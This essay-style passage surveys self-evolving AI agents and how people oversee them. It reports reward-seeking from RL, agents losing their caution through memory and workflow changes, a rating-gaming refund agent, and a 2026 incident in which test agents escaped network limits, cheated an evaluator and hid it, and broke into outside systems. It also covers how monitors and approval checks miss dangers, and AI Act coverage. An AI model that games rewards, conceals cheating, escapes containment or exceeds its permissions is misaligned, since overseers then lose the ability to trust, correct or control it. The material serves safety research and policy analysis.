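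In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was one person's project during a training course, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents weren't good enough. Even so, vigji's result is a good reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

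It is also debatable whether nobody gave o3 this aim, since designers built the grader. In Ecoffet and colleagues' terms, the late version followed the explicit incentive at the expense of the ideal objective, which is what the designers hoped the incentive would achieve. The model put its score ahead of the purpose of the scoring, but it didn't invent an exotic goal of its own.

The test doesn't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. Approval might be the goal itself, or a way to avoid further training that would change some other goal. The second possibility is more worrying, because the model would have no reason to keep behaving well once graders could no longer affect it.

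### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research study why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that spread a trait.

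*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, uses a simpler model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. It sorts an agent's attempts at tasks into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that use task-specific methods. In this model, training reinforces whichever kind scores higher. Both kinds improve with practice, and some of what the agent learns in one environment carries over to others.

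Suppose an agent makes 10,000 training attempts, divided evenly among its environments. It can practise a trick that works in only one environment 1,000 times if there are ten environments, but only ten times if there are 1,000. It can practise a strategy that works everywhere in all 10,000 attempts either way, so variety slows its learning of specialised tricks much more than its learning of the general strategy.

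That delay can determine which kind becomes dominant. In a simplified version of the model, suppose 1% of attempts start out reward-seeking and score 0.6 on average, while the others score 0.5. If training reinforces each kind in proportion to its score, the odds of a reward-seeking attempt grow by a factor of 1.2 each round until the task-specific methods score equally well.

| Task-specific methods catch up after | Final share of reward-seeking attempts |
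|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 6% |
| 20 rounds | 28% |
| 30 rounds | 71% |

This outcome depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward gives an advantage at the start and that what the model learns from it carries over at least as well as task-specific skill. *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the division of all attempts into two kinds.

A commenter on the post points out that reward-seeking isn't the only thing that is useful in many environments. Arithmetic is too, and so is trying to do what the user wants. Training in varied environments may therefore favour both reward-seeking and helpfulness over tricks that work in only a few. Which of the two it favours more would depend on how often the grader rewards something that users don't want. If the grader never does, training can't distinguish between them, and adding more environments of the same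 sort won't help. Højmark and colleagues similarly warn that broader training may not remove reward-seeking.

### Would self-set goals have the same effect?

If the hypothesis about variety is right, an agent that keeps inventing goals might become more of a reward-seeker, because it gives itself more varied training. This is an inference, not an experimental finding, and it applies to fewer systems than it might seem.

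The argument applies only to a single model that trains on many goals and can represent the process that scores it. Habitats trains a separate policy for each reward program, so no policy trains on many goals. Voyager never changes its model's weights. The robot arm in CURIOUS trains on many goals but cannot represent the process that scores it.

Absolute Zero fits the argument best, because whatever its one language model learns about the scoring is useful on every puzzle. The model usually can't get a high score for solving a puzzle without getting the answer right. There is more room to get a high score for writing a bad puzzle, since a puzzle can be hard without teaching anything.

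The variety of goals may also be smaller than it looks. The agent that Nachkov and colleagues left to choose its own tasks mostly wrote familiar programming exercises. A thousand such goals might not favour general strategies much more than ten would.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, decide its own reward. The model answered questions that were mostly about itself, then scored each answer from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria, and that score was the reward. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same questions in the same order.

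All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed to have humanlike feelings, one became a Party loyalist, and another learned to praise its own answer as "a full Band 10/10". This is close to the experiment Ecoffet and colleagues proposed for measuring how far copies of one search diverge, and here they diverged a lot. Zhong calls it a toy project, and a model's description of itself doesn't necessarily show what it would pursue. But the result suggests that chance can have a large influence when nothing outside the model anchors the reward.

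### Agents that lose their caution

Self-evolving agents can change without anyone retraining them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the word *misevolution* for such changes when they lead to unintended and possibly harmful behaviour. They studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

In two of their experiments, they gave agents requests for harmful code before and after the agents had worked on improving at ordinary programming:

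| What changed | Refused before | Refused after | Harmful request succeeded before | Harmful request succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, after three rounds of saving useful strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow, after 20 rounds of optimisation | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

Neither agent needed a new aim to produce these large losses of safety. The improved workflow made three attempts at each request and combined them, tending to prefer the most detailed answer. If each attempt independently had a 54.4% chance of producing harmful code, at least one of the three would do so about 91% of the time. A procedure that favored the most detailed answer could therefore greatly raise the rate of harm without any change to the underlying model.

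The experiments on weights bear more directly on agents that set their own goals, because they include the Absolute Zero models. After training on puzzles they had invented, those models did worse on safety tests, although the puzzles contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a longer test, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below where it had started. But Shao and colleagues compared each model with its earlier version, not with a model trained on similar puzzles written by people, so the decline might come from intensive training on code, regardless of who chooses the problems.

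One of the memory experiments comes closer to showing an agent acquire a new aim. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then started to favour refunds because they had earned good ratings. Its employer wanted satisfied customers without unreasonable refunds, but the agent had begun to pursue high ratings instead.

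Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of memories with this sort of misleading pattern and gave them to seven leading models. On average, the models acted against the interests of users or employers in 71.8% of cases. Telling them to treat the memories only as a reference reduced this to 51.4%, and without any memories it never happened. The tendency was therefore in the agent's memories, where people could find and delete it, and not in its weights. Because the researchers wrote the memories, the experiment can't show how often ordinary work would produce such a pattern.

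The results on tools are the weakest evidence of change. Agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of test cases, but they weren't compared with agents that didn't save their tools. Careless programming may explain some of those cases.

Harmless experience may be enough to make agents with memory less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) had agents learn only from harmless household tasks and tested them with harmful requests every 20 steps. The requests succeeded much more often after the first stages of learning, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining.

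Other agents carry forward what they learned from a harmful request. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a coding agent that completed a malicious request, saved the method as a skill and used what it had learned in a later session. Someone who checked only whether the agent was getting better at its work could have mistaken this for progress. An agent can also carry forward a mistake about what it is allowed to do. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) discusses tests of agents with false memories of receiving permission. These memories can lead the agents to take unauthorised actions. Such an agent might have no bad aim and sincerely act as if someone had approved.

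*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, sensibly concludes that evidence that an agent reuses memories, skills or updates successfully isn't evidence that it does so safely. But most of these studies don't measure whether agents acquire new aims. An agent that refuses fewer harmful requests is more dangerous when someone makes them, but it isn't pursuing harm on its own.

### When the evaluators change too

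Most self-evolving agents improve against a test that stays the same. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. The name refers partly to a hypothesis in biology that each species must keep adapting because its competitors are evolving too. In one experiment, some agents wrote papers and others reviewed them, and both improved over time. A panel of reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved writers' papers, up from 21.8%.

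A higher acceptance rate could mean that the papers were better, or that the writers had learned what the reviewers liked. The system has some protection against the second possibility, because new evaluators compete to replace old ones and it scores them on a separate set of examples with known answers. In one test, it trained a new reviewer on AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted. The new reviewer was equally strict with papers by machines and by humans. Replacing evaluators can therefore correct a bias that a fixed evaluator would have kept.

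This also makes the designers' control less direct, because they no longer fix the test that agents have to pass but still choose the examples that determine which evaluators survive. How well this works depends on those examples. If only five in a set of 500 involve some rare danger, an evaluator that gets all five wrong loses one percentage point of accuracy. It could still replace a safer evaluator by doing slightly better on the other 495.

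### Unauthorised actions during assigned tasks

In 2026, agents also caused trouble outside experiments on memory and mazes. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September brief from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines the main incident. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps.

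The panel treats this as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far that people could lose control of AI if capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intend. The agents weren't assigned to break into another company's systems, so they had apparently formed subgoals that nobody had foreseen. Instrumental convergence predicts roughly this behavior, although an agent that breaks rules to finish one task isn't necessarily seeking lasting power.

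Others think that agents which seem to have their own aims are pursuing their assigned tasks under weak restrictions. In *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, a consultant's commentary, Brinsa (2026) points out that the July break-in happened during a test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had relaxed some of the models' usual restrictions. Brinsa concludes that the models had not "spontaneously developed a political agenda".

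These readings are largely compatible. The panel's account gives little support for calling the agents "rogue" if that means they abandoned their assignment for a goal of their own. But relaxing a model's restrictions doesn't permit it to attack another company, and the agents got past network limits that were still in place. An agent can cause serious harm through the means it chooses even when its final goal is exactly the one it was assigned.

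Simply pursuing the task is a weaker explanation for why the agents tried to hide their cheating, because hiding a shortcut doesn't help solve the problem. It does help a reward-seeker, which wants a good score and expects to lose it if anyone notices the cheating. The agents may also be imitating people, since language models learn from human writing and people who cheat usually try to hide it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could change what the agents believe about the evaluator, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and see whether the concealment stops.

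The panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. But it cautions that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will be able to stop more capable ones.

An agent with a good record might stay safe as it becomes more capable if training gave it acceptable aims. But if it is safe because it can't yet do enough damage, each new model must be assessed again, even when its aims appear to be the same.

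## Whether people can oversee an agent that chooses its own goals

Reassessing each new model helps only if people can act on what they find. When an agent chooses its own goals, people can intervene in five ways. They can change the rule it uses to select goals, approve or refuse each new goal, limit its actions, review its results, and stop it.

### One compound and five checks

Suppose a chemical company gives an agent a small automated laboratory and asks it to keep looking for better flame retardants. The agent sets itself the goal of making a compound that nobody has made before, then heating it to see how it behaves. Nobody knows that the compound gives off a poisonous vapour when heated.

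The designers could have written a goal-selection rule that lowers a goal's score when a toxicity model predicts danger. This would exclude close relatives of known poisons but probably let this compound through, because the toxicity model was trained on compounds already tested, and a search for novelty moves away from those. A more cautious rule would add the margin of error to the model's prediction. If the prediction is 2 on a ten-point danger scale, with a margin of error of 1 for a familiar compound and 6 for an unfamiliar one, the scores are 3 and 8. Rejecting anything above 5 would stop the new compound, but it would also stop most of the other new compounds the company built the agent to find.

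If each new goal needs approval, a chemist reads the proposal before any work starts. The chemist might recognise a worrying feature of the proposed molecule, or ask why the plan doesn't include a test of the vapour. But the chemist approves only a description of the work, and the agent may later decide to make a related compound to explain a strange result. If each change like this needs a new approval, the chemist could face dozens of requests a day. If it doesn't, much of the agent's work goes ahead without approval.

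Limits on actions can work even if nobody suspects a danger. If the equipment can make only a tenth of a gram at a time and heats everything in a sealed cabinet, any vapour stays in the cabinet. The limits fail if the agent can get around them, for example by emailing an outside manufacturer to order a kilogram. They also delay useful work, since a tenth of a gram of flame retardant is too little to test whether it protects a sofa.

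A review of the results comes too late to prevent the first exposure to the vapour, but it can stop the company from making a tonne of the material. The review will reveal the vapour only if someone measured it, and an agent looking for fire resistance has little reason to measure it. Reviewers also need the instruments' own records, because agents sometimes leave awkward details out of their reports, as two models did in Epoch AI's test.

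Being able to stop the agent is useful once someone has noticed a problem, but it can't recover vapour that has escaped or a recipe the agent has already published. Engineers also have to design the stop carefully, because cutting the power to the whole laboratory could turn off the cooling for a reaction that is still producing heat.

A sensible company would use all five checks, but they aren't independent. The rule, the chemist and the reviewer draw on the same knowledge of chemistry, and people stop an agent only when they see a reason to. If the checks were independent and each missed one dangerous compound in five, only one in 3,125 would get past them all. But if one dangerous compound in 20 is dangerous in a way that nobody has thought of, only the limits on actions can stop it. If those limits still miss one in five, about one dangerous compound in 100 would get through, roughly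 30 times as many.

### Proposals for systems that keep changing

*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, the 2025 version of the position paper by Sheth and colleagues, proposes several checks for systems whose products keep changing. One is bounded exploration, which penalises or rejects anything more than a set distance, ε, from what the designers consider safe. A formula could measure this distance in simple domains, and a language model could judge it in complicated ones.

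How far the search can go depends on where the designers measure that distance from. If they measure from an original set of safe compounds, the search stays within ε of that set. If they measure from the latest accepted compound, 50 steps could take the search as far as 50ε away without breaking the rule. Distance is also an unreliable guide to danger in chemistry. Methanol is far more poisonous than the ethanol in drinks, although their molecules differ by only one carbon and two hydrogen atoms.

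A complexity budget would limit how complicated the system's products can get, so that people can still understand and evaluate them. Designers could raise or lower it as they learned more. For the chemistry agent, they might cap the number of steps in a synthesis. This would help the chemist follow the plan, but it wouldn't exclude simple poisons, such as carbon monoxide, whose molecules have two atoms.

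Layered oversight uses a monitor that needs few resources to check everything, and sends suspicious cases to reviewers that need more. In the earlier example of 500 proposals a day, five were dangerous and people could check 100. If a monitor flags 90% of the dangerous proposals and 5% of the harmless ones, it will send people about 29 a day, well below their limit. But it will miss a dangerous proposal about every two days, and adding more layers above it won't catch these, because those layers check only what it flags. The reviewers could use their other 71 checks on a random sample of the unflagged proposals, which would catch about 15% of the dangerous ones that the monitor missed.

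Sheth and colleagues also recommend repeating safety tests as the system changes and adjusting the tests' difficulty to its current abilities. They suggest running a second open-ended search that deliberately looks for harmful products. If the main system's products started to resemble the harmful ones, people could intervene before it produced something harmful itself.

The paper reports no experiments on these research proposals, but other studies offer some relevant evidence. Repeated tests of self-evolving agents revealed losses of safety that a single test at the start would have missed. These losses were harder to repair than to detect, since extra safety training did little for one Absolute Zero model. The Red Queen experiment gives some support for using evaluators that change along with the agents, although its evaluators judged papers rather than dangers.

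Bolouri and colleagues' conditions for using Habitats in the real world cover four of the five places, but none directly addresses the rule that determines which goals survive.

The conditions also require human approval only before deployment. In Habitats, a policy trains on its new goal before anyone considers deploying it. That is harmless in a simulator, but if training meant running real experiments, approval would come after the agent had made the compound. Rollback could restore the earlier software, but it couldn't undo an exposure. The Habitats experiments did take place in sandboxes, but results from a simulated cheetah don't show whether a sandbox would contain a capable agent.

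### Why human checking weakens

Approvals and reviews depend on people paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using AI agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them.

Someone who works with an agent usually has to get something done while also checking that the agent does it safely. The agent keeps asking for permission, and after a while the person stops reading the requests closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and tool commands faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced software developers, for example, tend to trust that an agent will follow its stated plan and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. People are also more likely to agree with a machine if they see its recommendation before forming their own view.

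Rare dangers make this worse. If one proposal in 100 is dangerous, a chemist who approves everything without reading it will be right 99% of the time. The chemist may get no sign that anything is wrong until an accident happens.

Skills also fade without practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators of a more capable system get less practice and are less ready to take over when it fails. A chemist who no longer plans experiments may lose the knowledge needed to judge an agent's plans, and a new chemist may never acquire it.

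Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired people approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training will favor such plans, and the next version will be harder to oversee. This is the same problem as reward-seeking, except that the grader is a person whose judgment is getting worse. It could happen without any intention to deceive.

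The argument rests on other people's research, much of it on chatbots, coding assistants and older kinds of automation. The evidence that people rely too much on such systems is fairly strong. The evidence that using them does lasting damage to people's thinking is weaker, and includes an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. We can't tell from this research how well a chemist would supervise an agent that picks its own experiments, though that seems harder than checking work the chemist had assigned.

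Some proposed remedies make people think before they approve. An overseer could write down a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or have to verify certain facts before the agent takes a consequential action. A chemist can't judge a goal the agent sets for itself before hearing it, but could list in advance the kinds of experiment that need extra tests. Employers could also rotate overseers, make sure they regularly do the work without AI, and avoid choosing overseers who benefit when the agent gets approval.

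Another remedy is to plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether people catch them. This measures attention directly, but only roughly. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still be missing up to 14% of similar errors, and may do worse on errors nobody thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues recognise that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure rather than to oversee well. Some early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much.

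One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise one action in a long plan already under way. They also doubt people will have enough time to adapt. These are good reasons not to wait for people to adapt on their own. But rotation and planted errors are also ways of adapting, so the objection may turn out to be right if employers adopt them.

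### Three ways to need less oversight

Two of the same researchers, Mitchell and Ghosh, had earlier proposed a more drastic answer with colleagues in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They favour keeping people in control and stopping short of systems that can write and run new code on their own, which they rank as the most autonomous. They argue that the risks to people grow with the amount of control people give up to an agent.

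This would prevent the chemistry agent from acting on its new goal alone, but it would also remove much of the speed that makes such agents attractive. It would also be hard to decide which agents to ban. Voyager wrote and ran its own programs in 2023, but they could only control a character in Minecraft, so a workable ban would have to consider what an agent's code can affect. The later paper on oversight raises the problem that if people approve requests without reading them, a system designed to be partly autonomous may be fully autonomous in practice.

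Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. The company could ask it how likely the new compound is to give off a poisonous vapour. Scientist AI would have no goal that depended on the experiment going ahead, so it would have no reason to play down the danger.

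Someone would still have to choose the questions and run the experiments, which gives up much of the speed of an autonomous agent. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another agent's action when the probability of harm is above a threshold. That would preserve more of the speed, but it would mean using an autonomous agent again. The threshold would also have to account for how many actions the agent takes. If it is 1% and an agent takes 500 actions a day with a 0.9% risk each, the guardrail will allow them all, and four or five a day will do harm on average. A system that only makes predictions could also become part of an agent if someone repeatedly asked it what a successful agent would do next and carried out the answer.

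Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes keeping the agents but dividing the decisions differently. People would set research priorities and acceptable risks, and agents would choose hypotheses and methods. Funders could reward independently checked progress towards a public goal without approving each project. Agents would also do much of the reviewing. The reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, so that they were less likely to make the same mistakes.

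Törnberg points out that rewarding progress towards fixed goals can make agents ignore unexpected discoveries and pursue whatever is easiest to measure. The proposal therefore allows open-ended exploration and lets people revise the goals. This makes it more flexible than a ban, but loses some of the control that fixed goals provided.

A bigger difficulty is that much of the danger comes from the methods agents use. Making the untested compound is a method of finding a flame retardant, and breaking into Hugging Face was a method that OpenAI's agents chose during an assigned test. The division therefore works only if the limits on acceptable risk apply to every step an agent takes. Törnberg treats the proposals as hypotheses that could be tested by giving similar groups of agents different rules. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for research agents that puts five of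 the paper's seven principles into practice. Such experiments could show whether agents stay within the limits, but not whether the people who set the limits had the right to set them.

### Does general intelligence rule out full control?

Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that no arrangement could give people near-total control of a generally intelligent agent. A person can specify the final goal, but the world is too complicated for anyone to plan every step, so the agent has to set its own subgoals. That takes autonomy, imagination and the ability to keep learning. The same abilities would let it deceive and disobey. An agent that keeps learning could also lose the good behaviour it started with.

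Minai argues that monitoring will fail because it relies on people to anticipate what could go wrong, and that kill switches will be "both counterproductive and futile". Minai says people should settle for bounded alignment, meaning that an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, and compares this to what we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals.

The trade-off is real: in the chemistry example, each limit that made the agent safer also made it less useful. But part of the conflict comes from Minai's definition of general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf. An agent that made brilliant discoveries entirely on behalf of people wouldn't clearly qualify. An agent that is able to disobey also may not be inclined to, and a sealed cabinet contains the vapour whatever the agent's values are. The argument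 is more convincing for the agents Minai expects, spread across the world on machines that nobody supervises, than for one agent in a laboratory that its owners control.

The human standard may also be too low, because one careless chemist can do only limited damage, while a company can run thousands of copies of an agent with the same fault. Minai would teach agents values in stages from the beginning, as people teach children, and make their drives more like those of animals so that people can understand them. Understanding would help overseers, but self-preservation is one of the most basic animal drives and would give an agent a reason to resist being stopped.

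### Stopping and containing agents in practice

Agents have already escaped tests meant to contain them. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that one of Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing login details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a pause so that safety research can catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed the idea.

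A pause would give people time to improve their checks, but it wouldn't help them notice an agent that is already misbehaving. Nobody noticed what the OpenClaw agent had done to its own instructions for two weeks. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should make clear what they could require after an incident, which might include restricting internet access until the company deals with the safety problems. Cutting off the internet from the start would protect people better because it wouldn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but an agent that has to order chemicals or work with outside laboratories needs internet access.

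### Does the EU's AI Act cover agents during testing?

Legal experts disagree about whether European Union regulators could impose such restrictions on a model still in testing. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Soares, it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

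But the Act, as Apollo Research quotes it, "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service. According to the preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lawmakers wanted to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test at the time, and so was an Anthropic model that got into the systems of three outside organisations.

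Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption clearly covers these cases. In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test as putting an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official accepts that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but argues that it can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

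The comparison makes sense as policy, since other people suffer the same harm whether or not the model was on sale, but it is less clear as law. Companies have to assess a model's risks before it escapes for the assessment to be useful, and the official says the Commission won't enforce the Act during that period. In September, the Commission had told Soares that these duties last for a model's "entire lifecycle", starting with its main training run. That reading would solve the problem, but it is hard to reconcile with a broad exemption for testing.

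*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A planned trial on live websites might therefore fall under the Act, but it is less clear that a test becomes a real-world one if the agent escapes. Apollo Research reads the exemption as ending with any deployment, including use inside the company that built the model, though it sees some uncertainty for general-purpose models.

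In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the topics include whether the companies' models run in environments they can't break out of. By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January.

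Even a broad reading might not cover the chemistry agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones, and many agents are not classed as high-risk. Lawmakers have also delayed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, which is a poor fit for an agent that keeps learning and choosing new goals. It also has a separate exemption for systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, and this one continues after the system goes into use. A university running the agent to study how materials burn might qualify more easily than a company that plans to sell its flame retardant.
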